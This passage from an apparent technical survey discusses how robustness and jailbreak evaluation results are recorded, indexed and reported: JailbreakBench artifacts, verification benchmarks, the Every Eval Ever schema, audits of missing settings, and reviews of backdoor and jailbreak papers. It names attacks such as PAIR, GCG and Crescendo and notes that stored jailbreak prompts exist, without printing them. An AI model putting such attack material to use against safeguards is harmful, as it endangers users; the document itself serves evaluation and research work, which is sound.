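For language models, a collection can keep the attack's output as well as its score. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark launched in 2024, does this for 100 harmful requests. It stores the output in files called artifacts, each covering one attack on one target model. A user who looks up the PAIR attack on Vicuna 13B gets a numbered list with one entry per request. Each entry includes the original request and its category, the prompt the attack produced, the model's response, the number of queries and the judge's verdict.

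A lookup for "PAIR, Vicuna 13B, request 75" therefore returns readable text. If the judge made a mistake, the reader can see it, and anyone can apply a better judge to the same responses without rerunning the attack. This would have helped with the translation attack described earlier. Because the entries are numbered, a reader can also count the requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeded, which RobustBench's summary files don't allow.

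Artifacts also record the attack type, and list "transfer" separately from "white-box". This makes it hard to mistake a prompt computed on one model and sent to another for a white-box attack on the second, which was the confusion in the DEEPSEC case.

Each entry in the files has only one prompt, along with a query count, even if the attack tried dozens of prompts. Readers therefore can't recalculate the success rate under a different aggregation rule.

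Stored prompts are useful for a quick check of a new defence, but they aren't adapted to it, and developers can patch models against them once they are public. A low success rate with stored prompts belongs in a separate field from the result of running the attack again to generate new prompts.

### Networks, properties and time limits

Verification researchers have the most precise index because their programs need an exactly stated problem before they can prove anything. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers since 2020. Each of its benchmarks has a table with one row per problem and three columns: the network file, the file specifying the property to check, and the time limit in seconds.

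The property file gives a lower and an upper limit for every input value and describes the outputs that would count as a violation, so it doesn't need a field called ε. For an attack on an image at 8/255, the limits are 0.4686 and 0.5314 for a pixel value of 0.5. For a pixel value of 0, they are 0 and 0.0314 if the benchmark's designers clip the limits to the valid range. These limits already account for the test image, the pixel scale and the budget, so two verifiers can't interpret them differently.

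Each verifier's outcome on each problem is stored separately, so readers can count how many problems at least one verifier solved. A verifier may prove that no violation exists, find one, or fail to decide within the time limit. If it reports a violation, it must supply the input that causes it, which the organisers can run through the network to check. A confirmed violation also shows that any verifier that claimed a proof for the same problem was wrong.

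The format is easier for computers to use than for people. Someone who searches for "ℓ∞, 8/255" has to rely on file names or reconstruct the budget from thousands of limits. If the network takes normalised images, the limits are also normalised, so 8/255 is no longer recognisable in them. Separate limits for each input value also can't describe an ℓ2 budget, where the allowed change to one pixel depends on the changes to all the others.

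The time limit is less precise than the other two columns because the amount of computation done in a second depends on the machine, and the competition has let teams choose between machines with different processors. A verifier that solves a problem in 100 seconds on a GPU might need much longer on a CPU, so a record of "unsolved after 100 seconds" should also name the hardware.

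## Should a result be identified by its settings or by an arbitrary number?

RobustBench's software would save a network's results at ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255 to the same file, because the file path leaves out ε. A collection can prevent this by including more settings in the identifier or by giving every run an arbitrary number. Every Eval Ever, a recent attempt at a common format for AI test results, uses arbitrary numbers, but these have drawbacks too.

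### One result, three identifiers

Model A from the earlier invented table keeps 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. A collection could identify this result in any of these ways (the codes are invented):

| Method | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Composite key | model A, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255, AutoAttack |
| Fingerprint | `7d10c3…`, a hash of those five settings |
| Random identifier | `9b2e61d0-…`, drawn when someone stores the run |

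A composite key is a group of fields that together identify a record. People can read it and search by any part of it. But if its designer leaves out ε, Model A's score of 66% at 4/255 has the same key as its score of 44% at 8/255. A simple program will replace the old score with the new one without warning, while a database with a uniqueness rule will reject the new one, so the collection loses a correct result either way.

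A key that includes every possible setting, even the seed, the date and the version of every library, rarely matches another record, so readers can't use it to find results to compare. If someone repeats a test with identical settings, the two results still get the same key.

A fingerprint packs any number of settings into one short code, which is convenient for file names and for checking whether two long lists of settings are equal. If ε isn't among the settings, records that differ only in ε get the same fingerprint. A fingerprint also can't show that two records are similar, so model A's records at 4/255 and 8/255 get codes that look as unrelated as those of two different models on different data. To find records that agree on everything except the model, a program needs a separate fingerprint that leaves the model out.

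If the fingerprint is the record's only identifier, the index also loses results from repeated tests. In the audit of GPT-4o described earlier, the May and June results differed but would have had the same fingerprint. The index would have overwritten the May result or rejected the June one, losing the evidence that something had changed.

Random identifiers avoid all of these clashes. The usual kind, a version 4 UUID, has 122 random bits. The chance that any two among n of them coincide is about:

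$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{122}}$$

If each record is identified by a random number, the chance that any two of 230,000 records share one is about 5 in 10²⁷. However, the same run can enter the collection several times under different numbers. For example, one person might upload the log, another copy the score from the paper, and a third take it from a leaderboard. If the score is 44%, the collection then has three records of 44%, which look like three measurements that agree.

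Finding such duplicates later is hard because different runs can have equal scores. In the seed tests described earlier, one network had practically the same score in all four AutoAttack runs. A program that deleted records with equal settings and equal scores would probably have kept only one of those four runs.

### Standard forms

Hash functions work on characters, so they give different codes to different spellings of the same number. A toy hash shows how. Take each character's standard computer code (46 for a full stop, 47 for a slash, 48 to 57 for the digits 0 to 9), multiply it by the character's position in the text, and add up the products:

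| Text | Toy hash |
|---|---|
| 0.031 | 733 |
| 8/255 | 777 |
| 0.0313725 | 2301 |

Real hash functions produce much longer codes, but they have the same problem. A program therefore has to put each value into a standard form before it computes the fingerprint. For ε, a fraction in lowest terms on the 0-to-1 pixel scale works well. The program reduces 16/510 to 8/255, and it can safely convert 0.0313725 to the same fraction, because 0.0313725 is 8/255 rounded to seven decimals.

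The value 0.031 is harder to standardize because it isn't always a rounded 8/255, as the RobustBench leaderboard showed. Converting every 0.031 to 8/255 will merge results with different budgets, but never converting it will separate results with the same budget. The only way to tell which budget was used is to check the attack's code or the attacked images. Until someone does, the record should keep the published text next to the standard form.

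Model names need the same treatment. Every Eval Ever (Batzner et al.) converts logs from Inspect, an evaluation program. Its converter changes `ollama/qwen2.5:0.5b` to `ollama/qwen2.5-0.5b`, which only replaces a colon. It can also change `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` to `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` if the logged outputs give the dated version. The new name identifies the model more precisely but no longer shows that it ran on Microsoft's Azure service, so that fact needs its own field.

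Even the name of the score can hide a difference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it depends on the unit that the evaluator divides by:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Perplexity is exp(L/N), where L is the total loss on the text and N is the number of tokens or words. From the same total loss for Llama 2 7B, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A fingerprint that records the metric only as "perplexity" doesn't distinguish these two measurements. "ASR on HarmBench" also has two meanings, so it causes the same problem.

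Unrecorded defaults can make fingerprints unreliable. If one record lists "AutoAttack" and another lists "AutoAttack, standard variant", the fingerprints differ even though the runs may be identical. Different runs can also get the same fingerprint. If no record mentions Ollama's default penalty for repeated words, runs with and without it look the same, although the penalty affected scores in the comparison of engines described earlier. The program that ran the attack should therefore write out every default before hashing, because it has the actual values.

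### Missing values

Writing "unknown" for a missing setting in a key is dangerous because a program that compares keys as text will treat two unknown values as equal. For example, it would match two attack success rates that both have "attempts: unknown", even if one attacker made a single attempt per goal and the other made 392.

Relational databases avoid this with a special empty value, NULL. NULL = NULL doesn't evaluate to true, so an ordinary search never matches one unknown value with another. Fingerprints lack this protection, because a hash function treats "unknown" like any other word. The safest rule is not to compute a fingerprint if an important setting is unknown. "Not applicable" should still match, however, because two jailbreak tests without a pixel budget do agree on that point.

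Every Eval Ever's stated policy is to omit an unknown setting and record that it is missing, rather than silently fill in a default. The details are still unsettled. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of contributors' comments from July 2026, suggests "unknown" for the name and version of unidentified software, but leaves open whether that word suits every text field and number. On a related website, the EvalEval Coalition shows missing values as gaps and never estimates them.

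Two of the project's own converters don't fully follow this policy. If a log from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used test program, has no numeric score for an example, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. This makes the model look worse than it may be on an exam question, but would make it look safer in an attack log where 1 means that the attack succeeded. The converter for Stanford's HELM collection uses the time of conversion if the log doesn't record when the test ran, which could link an old result to a newer version of a hosted model.

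### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever started in February 2026 as a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. It consists of a JSON format, programs that convert existing results, and a public database. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 different reporting formats. In their June 2026 paper, Batzner and colleagues divide the information into five blocks:

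| Block | Examples of its contents |
|---|---|
| Source | who produced the result, whether it comes from a document or a test run, and whether the evaluator developed the model |
| Model | name, developer, and the hosting provider or local engine |
| Configuration | temperature, output limit, prompt template, tools |
| Results | score, metric, whether lower is better, uncertainty |
| Individual examples (optional) | prompts, responses, reference answers and scores, in a companion file |

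The companion file has one line per example and supports single answers, conversations and agents that use tools. For agents, it can record every tool call. Each line can also include a hash of the original input and the reference answer, so readers can match examples across models even if the benchmark's numbering changes.

A valid record needs only the schema version, an identifier, its creation time, the source, the test software, the model and the results. Temperature and most other settings are optional. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors may leave fields blank so that valuable data stays in the system. A stricter format would exclude many published results, since nobody can fill in what a paper never reported.

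Each file is named with a UUID and contains a second, readable identifier made from the test's name, the model's name and the time the record was created. Contributors to the July review asked whether this separates two runs of the same model with different settings. It does, but only if the records have different creation times. If a program converted a batch of runs and gave them all one timestamp, Model A's results at 4/255 and 8/255 could get the same readable identifier. And if someone converts the same log twice, it gets two readable identifiers. A contributor admitted that the project has no good readable way to identify "slightly different params".

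According to the EvalEval Coalition, files for two tests, `arc_easy` and `arc_challenge`, once got the same UUID-based name. Independent random UUIDs would almost never match, so the program must have reused or derived an identifier. The contributors have closed that issue, but in July they still wanted the instructions to specify whether UUIDs must be random.

Batzner and colleagues rejected a single fingerprint because they don't want to assume that any fixed set of parameters uniquely identifies an evaluation. Their design keeps repeated, conflicting and incomplete results visible, and leaves removing duplicates to whoever analyses the data. The validator flags likely duplicates based on model, benchmark, metric and evaluator, but doesn't reject them.

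The history of the schema supports the decision to identify results by an arbitrary number. Version 0.2.0 had no field for the test software, while version 0.2.2 requires one. Any fingerprint built from the fields of 0.2.0 would have omitted the software, the cause of the best-known conflict in the database.

### One model with scores of 63.7 and 48.8

That conflict concerns LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model scored 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap by running several models on three versions of the test code:

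| Model | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness | Original MMLU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

All three versions used the same questions, with five worked examples before each one. They differed slightly in the wording of the prompt and considerably in how they read off the answer:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
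- HELM had the model produce the next piece of text, which had to be the correct letter. If some other word was more probable than all four letters, the answer was wrong.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, meaning the letter plus the text after it.

LLaMA leads Falcon by 6.6 points with HELM but trails it by 3.9 with the Harness. No fixed correction can convert scores between the two, because GPT-NeoX scores higher with the Harness than with HELM.

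In Every Eval Ever, both LLaMA scores are valid records with their own UUIDs. The validator doesn't flag them as duplicates because they list different software. A reader still has to choose the one that answers their question, and the software's name isn't enough for that. The Harness's contributors later changed its MMLU code to match the original, so the Harness should now give LLaMA a score close to 63.6%, and only the version distinguishes that result from the earlier 48.8%.

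Arbitrary identifiers and fingerprints can coexist, and the project may end up with both. In July 2026, the contributors had an open proposal for "canonical identity" tools, including commands to add such identities to existing records. A wrong fingerprint does far less damage if it is only used to help people find similar records than if it is used to determine which records may exist.

The project's tool for copying scores to Hugging Face's model pages shows the risk of a short key. For each model, it compares results by dataset and task. It marks a new score as already present if the page has the same score, and reports a conflict if the scores differ. The EvalEval Coalition designed the tool for four general benchmarks, and a person reviews its report before anything goes online. The tool would often make mistakes with attack results. It would report a conflict between Model A's 44% and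 66%, although both are correct, and it would treat two different attacks with equal success rates as a single result.

### Where would an attack go?

Every Eval Ever can store robustness results, but it has no dedicated fields for most of the facts that make them comparable:

| Fact | Place in the schema |
|---|---|
| Target model, provider or engine | dedicated fields |
| Temperature and output limit | dedicated fields |
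| Judge model and its instructions | dedicated fields |
| Rule for combining several judges | dedicated field |
| Attack, version and settings | free-form |
| Norm, ε, pixel scale, attacker's knowledge | free-form |
| Attempts per goal and aggregation rule | free-form |
| Model that writes the attack prompts | free-form |
| Judge's true and false positive rates | free-form |
| Upper or lower bound | free-form |

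Some existing fields look suitable but aren't. The rule for combining judges, with options for a majority vote, several averages and the median, describes how several judges score one response. It doesn't cover how one judge's verdicts on 50 responses become a verdict on the goal. The field for the maximum number of attempts refers to how often an agent may submit its work, with a default of 1, but someone could easily enter the attacker's attempts there. The "lower is better" field is ambiguous for an attack success rate, because a low rate is good for the model and bad for the attack. The record describes a model, so the sensible entry is "true".

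The schema doesn't allow new top-level fields, so a contributor can't add one called `threat_model`. It does allow free-form entries in several places, including the model details and generation settings. One contributor might write `"epsilon": "8/255"` and another `"eps": 0.0313725`, perhaps in different places. Both records can pass validation, but a search for either entry will miss the other. These settings can't serve as a key until contributors agree on their names, positions and standard forms.

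Dedicated fields would be better. Batzner and colleagues accept a field if at least one existing framework or published result reports it, most contributors consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score, and others can be expected to report it in future. A perturbation budget clearly meets the first requirement, since RobustBench stores one with every entry. It is less certain that most contributors would consider it necessary, because the project mainly covers ordinary tests of language models.

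The companion file's hash covers the raw input and the reference answer, so if a contributor enters the jailbreak prompt as the raw input, every attack on the same request gets a different hash. It would be better to enter the original request as the raw input and put the jailbreak in the optional field for the formatted input, so that readers can match a request across attacks.

### Corrections and tampering

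Suppose someone discovers that Model A's 44% was measured at a budget of 16/255, not 8/255. Editing the stored record would fix the database, but it would also make it impossible to reproduce any analysis that had used the old version. Batzner and colleagues therefore propose keeping accepted records permanently. A correction is a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. A withdrawn record stays in place with a flag and a reason. If two parties disagree about a result, the maintainers mark it as disputed and keep both versions.

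This is still a plan, since nobody had disputed a record when they wrote it. It also contradicts itself slightly, because adding a pointer or a flag to a permanent record changes the file and therefore its checksum, which is a hash of the whole file. Version 0.2.2 also lists no top-level field for these pointers. Storing corrections in a separate table would leave the old files untouched.

A reader can use a checksum from a trustworthy source to detect whether someone has altered the score, but not a random identifier or a fingerprint of the settings. Every Eval Ever can store a checksum for the companion file. Regulators may want more than a checksum. By August 2027, every EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can test systems under supervision before selling them. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) includes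 a tamper-evident log of code versions, parameters and results among the requirements for such testing.

One way to build such a log is to include the previous hash when hashing each entry, so changing an old score changes every later hash. Whoever controls the entire log could still recompute all the hashes, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest one. Buscemi and colleagues likewise say the protection depends partly on who holds the published hash. In their software, tamper-evident logging works for two components so far.

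### What test software writes down

The best source for a record is the log that the test software writes during the run, because nobody has to type in the settings afterwards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *Log Files*, its Inspect software writes one log for each task it evaluates. The log includes the dataset, model, task arguments, generation settings, package versions and individual examples. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that exports a run's configuration from its log, and its *Log Viewer* mentions the git revision, which identifies the exact state of the code.

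Inspect Flow, a related tool, uses settings to tell tasks apart. According to Meridian Labs, once a task is registered properly, the tool treats versions with different arguments as different tasks. If a researcher passes ε to the task as an argument, runs at 4/255 and 8/255 count as separate tasks. If ε is fixed in the code, both runs have the same arguments, and only the code revision can distinguish them.

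The LM Evaluation Harness records separate hashes for each example's dataset entry, prompt and target answer. Unlike a single hash, these show which part changed between runs. If two runs have the same entry hash but different prompt hashes, the model got the same question in different words. This would normally happen when two jailbreaks pursue the same goal. If the entry hashes also differ, the runs may have used different questions, as in the Entity-Matching case described earlier.

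OpenEval, another public collection, uses identifiers that people can read. For example, `wildbench_20260220T224823Z_0_gemini-3-pro-preview_0` combines the benchmark, the time of import, the question number, the model and the response number. It leaves out the temperature, so the identifiers of responses generated at two different temperatures could differ only in the last digit. Importing a question again later would presumably give it a new identifier, creating duplicates as random identifiers do.

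Each repeated attempt needs its own number. In NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, each line has a problem number and an optional repeat number, which defaults to 0. If a contributor forgets to enter the repeat number for 50 attempts at a goal, all 50 lines look like the same attempt. The analysis also averages the repeats for each problem, so one success in 50 attempts counts as 0.02. It would count as 1 under a rule that treats a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, but anyone who wants to apply that rule has to go back to the individual lines.

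### An illustrative schema for robustness results

The schema below is an original illustration, not the design of any existing collection. It gives each run a random identifier and keeps the settings in separate tables, so that readers can choose the key to suit their question. There is one table for each argument of the score function S(m, φ, D, T, a, r), and three more for runs, outcomes and corrections:

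| Table | Primary key | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `model_id` | hash of the weights, or dated name |
| `config` | `config_id` | preprocessing or system prompt, decoding, engine, precision, added defences |
| `dataset` | `dataset_id` | name, version, split, hash of the list of inputs |
| `threat` | `threat_id` | norm, ε, pixel scale, valid range, goal, knowledge |
| `attack` | `attack_id` | name, code version, every setting with defaults written out |
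| `scoring` | `scoring_id` | judge, threshold, aggregation rule, denominator, type of bound |
| `run` | `run_id` | the six keys above, date, seed, score, checksum of the log |
| `outcome` | `run_id`, `input_id`, `attempt` | prompt, response, verdict |
| `correction` | `correction_id` | old run, new run if there is one, reason, date |

Two of the tables look like this in SQL, the usual language for relational databases:

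```sql
CREATE TABLE threat (
  threat_id   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  norm        TEXT,
  eps         TEXT,   -- '8/255', 'not applicable', or NULL if unknown
  pixel_scale TEXT,
  valid_range TEXT,
  goal        TEXT,
  knowledge   TEXT,
  UNIQUE (norm, eps, pixel_scale, valid_range, goal, knowledge)
);

CREATE TABLE run (
  run_id     UUID PRIMARY KEY,
  model_id   INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES model,
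  config_id  INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES config,
  dataset_id INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES dataset,
  threat_id  INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES threat,
  attack_id  INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES attack,
  scoring_id INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES scoring,
  tested_on  DATE,
  seed       BIGINT,
  score      NUMERIC NOT NULL,
  log_hash   TEXT,
  UNIQUE (log_hash, scoring_id)
);
```

The uniqueness rule in `threat` lets each fully known threat model appear only once. Most databases treat NULLs as distinct in this rule, so a result with an unknown ε can get its own row and won't match any other result by accident. If a paper used the same unstated ε for two models, their runs can share a row, because the comparison is still fair with respect to ε.

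The `run` table has no uniqueness rule for the settings, so it can hold repeated tests. However, the same log can't be stored twice under the same scoring rule. Two judges can still score the same responses, because each judge has its own `scoring_id`. Results copied from papers have no log, so a person has to check them for duplicates.

This query finds pairs of models that faced the same test:

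```sql
SELECT a.model_id AS model_1, a.score AS score_1,
       b.model_id AS model_2, b.score AS score_2
FROM run a
JOIN run b
  ON  a.config_id  = b.config_id
  AND a.dataset_id = b.dataset_id
  AND a.threat_id  = b.threat_id
  AND a.attack_id  = b.attack_id
  AND a.scoring_id = b.scoring_id
  AND a.model_id   < b.model_id
WHERE a.run_id NOT IN (SELECT old_run FROM correction)
  AND b.run_id NOT IN (SELECT old_run FROM correction);
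```

The last condition of the join ensures that the models differ and that each pair appears only once. The final two lines leave out corrected and withdrawn results, and they work as long as every row in `correction` names an old run. The query returns only the fair pair from the four invented records at the beginning, Model A with 44% and Model B with 52%. To compare attacks instead, a reader would require equal models and different attacks.

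Requiring the same `config` can be too strict, for example when someone is choosing between ImageNet classifiers with different input sizes. They can delete that line from the query, and anyone who reads the query can then see that it doesn't require the same `config`.

For a large collection, the database also needs an index on these columns so that it doesn't have to read every row. Their order matters, just as a phone book sorted by surname is little help in finding everyone called Maria. Since the main question leaves the model open, `model_id` should come last:

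```sql
CREATE INDEX same_test ON run
  (dataset_id, threat_id, attack_id, scoring_id, config_id, model_id);
```

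## How much of this information is reported in practice?

Two audits from 2026 suggest that very little of this information is reported. Both cover AI evaluation in general, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and neither shows separately how often each field is filled in for attack results. Reviews of security research are more relevant, but they cover items such as released code and model versions, not perturbation budgets or attempts per goal.

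### Fill rates in Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often the fields in the Every Eval Ever database have a value. They worked out a rate for each of the 31 formats that the results came in, then averaged the 31 rates. These are some of the averages:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
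| Sample size for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

A reader can nearly always find out which model took which test, but usually not how the model ran.

The inference platform is the service that ran the model. Its 27% drops to about 1% if every result counts equally, instead of every format. Of roughly 230,000 results, 184,929 have no entry for the platform and another 42,260 have the entry "unknown". The two averages are:

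$$\text{by format} = \frac{1}{31}\sum_{f=1}^{31} r_f \qquad\qquad \text{by result} = \frac{\sum_f n_f\, r_f}{\sum_f n_f}$$

Here r_f is the share of results in format f that name a platform, and n_f is the number of results in that format. The gap arises because a few sources supply most of the data. The research-paper website alphaXiv alone supplies 162,616 results, or 71%. If none of those named a platform, the average by result couldn't exceed 29%, even if every other result named one. If they all share one format, they contribute only about 3% of the weight in the average by format.

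The 1% figure applies to a result picked at random from the database, while the 27% figure is a better guide to how different groups report. Neither is an estimate for the whole field, because the database holds whatever contributors chose to import.

A field can be empty even if the evaluator reported everything. Every Eval Ever has a separate field for the engine of a locally run model, so the platform field can correctly be blank for such a model. The database also includes 545 results for human test-takers, to whom sampling temperature doesn't apply. A paper may also give the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database with the scores. The fill rates therefore show how much information users can find in the database, which may be less than evaluators published.

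### Evaluation Cards

The same database lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, as if they were two models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to clean up such duplicates before looking for gaps. The tool combines results from Every Eval Ever with model catalogues and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. At the time of the audit, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Because it uses results from Every Eval Ever, the second audit doesn't independently confirm the first.

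The tool first maps variants of a name, such as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` and `OpenAI GPT-4`, to stable identifiers. This groups a model's scattered results, but it can also merge results from different versions, because `gpt-4-0613` is one particular version of GPT-4. *Chasing Shadows* illustrates the problem with a published method for detecting hate speech, whose designers had said only that they used GPT-4. In a new test, `gpt-4-0613` caught 82% of the hateful posts and `gpt-4-0125-preview` caught 41%.

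The tool then gives each score a place in a five-level hierarchy. Reuel and colleagues use GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" as an example:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | several benchmarks that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | part of a benchmark | advanced maths |
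| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

Readers can now see that the 0.994 doesn't cover everything called MATH. But the hierarchy has no level for an attack or a threat model. Unless someone put the attack's name into the split or the metric, the success rates of PAIR and GCG on HarmBench would have the same path and look like conflicting measurements of one quantity.

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric path, the tool checks whether the temperature and maximum output length are recorded. For AI agents, it also checks for the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one of these fields. The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the agent results lack both the evaluation plan and the run limits.

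The other 3.5% aren't necessarily reproducible, because the check doesn't cover the seed or the hardware. It also works only for language models. A complete record of an AutoAttack run on an image classifier would fail the check, because image classifiers have no temperature setting.

Developers reported less of this information than third parties did. The collection has results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers filled in 0.0%.

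Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark on 28 fields, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. Automatically generated descriptions supply many of these fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, and the median benchmark probably didn't. The median score therefore partly measures how many descriptions the software had produced, and a benchmark with a thorough paper could still score badly.

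The third finding is that different organisations often report different results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. This sample is small and unusual, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. The rate they give for all pairs with results from more than one party is much lower, at 7.2%, presumably because many of those pairs have no metric in common.

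The threshold makes no allowance for chance, which would be a serious problem for attack results. Suppose two labs run the same attack on the same 50 requests, and each request has a 50% chance of success. The standard deviation of the difference between their success rates is:

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

The two rates would differ by more than five percentage points about 62% of the time, even with identical settings. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a five-point gap is much better evidence that something differed.

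### Reviews of security research

The largest review, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), covers 744 papers that used machine learning and were published at the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 312 fully described their models' hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers), 165 described some and 267 described none. About 60% came without code.

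Olszewski and colleagues then tried to run the code from the other 298. More than half of it didn't run. In 59 cases it reproduced the paper's results to within 5%, which is 20% of the papers with code and 8% of all 744. They spent at most an hour setting up each program and ten hours training each model, so some of the failed programs might have worked with more time. Many of the papers use machine learning as a security tool, for example to detect malware, and don't study attacks on the models.

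*Chasing Shadows* reviews 72 more recent papers, from 2023 and 2024, all on language models and security. About half study the security or safety of the models themselves. Two reviewers read each paper and checked whether it identified the exact model, including details such as the version and quantisation level. 53 papers (73.6%) did not, and another nine did so only for part of the work. None of these 62 papers mentioned the problem. Attack success rates can differ greatly between versions of the same model, so this omission alone rules out many close comparisons.

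Reporting on backdoors is better in some respects. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, so it isn't the same problem as an adversarial example, but researchers also measure it with an attack success rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common title for reviews in computer security.) About 80% of the papers released code and 58% considered an adaptive attacker. These are the shares that reported the two main scores:

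| Score | Papers at AI conferences | Papers at security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | about 48% | about 39% |

Some of the gaps are legitimate, because a defence that only detects backdoors may need other measures. But if a defence changes the model, the attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues ran published defences themselves, several stopped the attack by damaging the model so badly that its accuracy on ordinary images fell to almost nothing. A record with only the attack success rate would make these defences look excellent.

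Papers on adversarial examples can omit a network's accuracy without an attack. *SoK* (2024), a review of image attacks, needed this number to match networks across papers. When a paper didn't report it, *SoK* used a value from another paper and printed it in italics to mark it as unreliable.

There is less evidence on jailbreak papers. *The Great Pretender* states that most of them omit the target model's temperature, but gives no count. Its experiments suggest that the judge's temperature matters more, though the check in *Evaluation Cards* doesn't cover it. Changing the target's temperature moved success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the Crescendo attack's success rate from 86% to 32% when success required ten harmful verdicts out of ten.

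According to the paper, the target's temperature need not be reported because it never changed the ranking of the attacks. That conclusion is too lenient, because the tests used a small set of prompts and an 18-point difference in score matters to anyone who copies the score into a table of other people's results.

Some jailbreak papers report more than a single number. Maple and colleagues note that PAIR's designers tested different attack budgets and attacker models, and that the bijection learning paper plots the success rate against one of the attack's settings. By contrast, the abstract of the CodeAttack paper gives only a best-case figure.

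### Why fields stay empty

The simplest reason is that researchers have had no common place to put the information. Batzner and colleagues point out that most results come from academic papers, which have no shared layout and which computers can't easily read. A database may therefore have empty fields even when a paper states every setting.

Cost is another reason information goes unreported, mainly when it requires extra runs. *AdvAD* (2025), a paper on image attacks that people can't easily see, leaves out error bars for some experiments and cites limited computing resources. It says the method gives consistent results with a fixed random seed, but a fixed seed repeats the same random choices, so it can't show how much the results would vary with other seeds. Cost also makes missing details harder to recover later. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the tests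 in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the expensive tests of agents.

Writing down a temperature takes almost no effort, so effort can't explain most of the empty fields in the audits. Sometimes nobody recorded the details at the time, which is why it's unclear what each judge received in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

Companies may also keep settings secret. Batzner and colleagues expect some labs to go on omitting the generation settings of proprietary systems. Researchers seldom explain why they leave information out, so it is hard to tell how often secrecy is the reason. In the review by Olszewski and colleagues, 269 papers didn't share the data they had collected, and 243 of them gave no reason. The other 26 mentioned sensitive or proprietary data.

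Secrecy is easier to justify for attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes its attacks only in general terms, because full details could help people reproduce the attacks or game the benchmark. MLCommons keeps complete internal records, including each attack's origin, code, generation settings and validation results. Keeping these records private protects the prompts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two versions of the benchmark used the same attack. A public identifier for each attack version would let them check this without seeing the prompts. The argument for secrecy also doesn't apply to facts such as the number of attempts per goal or the judge's error rates, which are of little use to an attacker.

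### What laws and conferences require

The wording of the EU's AI Act is looser than a mandate for reproducible risk assessments, which is how Batzner and colleagues describe it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results. For high-risk systems, the documentation must include the metrics for robustness and dated, signed test reports and logs. The Act doesn't list fields such as the perturbation budget or the number of attempts, and most of this documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

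The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more concrete but voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal an obvious fault, such as a judge that counts translations as harmful answers, but they are far too few to recalculate a success rate. In the United States, NIST published a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026, which is also voluntary.

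NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with each paper. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, reproduces the checklist's guidelines. Authors must say whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, answering yes, no or not applicable with a short justification. They don't have to release code, but they must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. A "yes" doesn't include the settings themselves, so it can't be used to fill in those fields in a database.

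### Complete or partial records?
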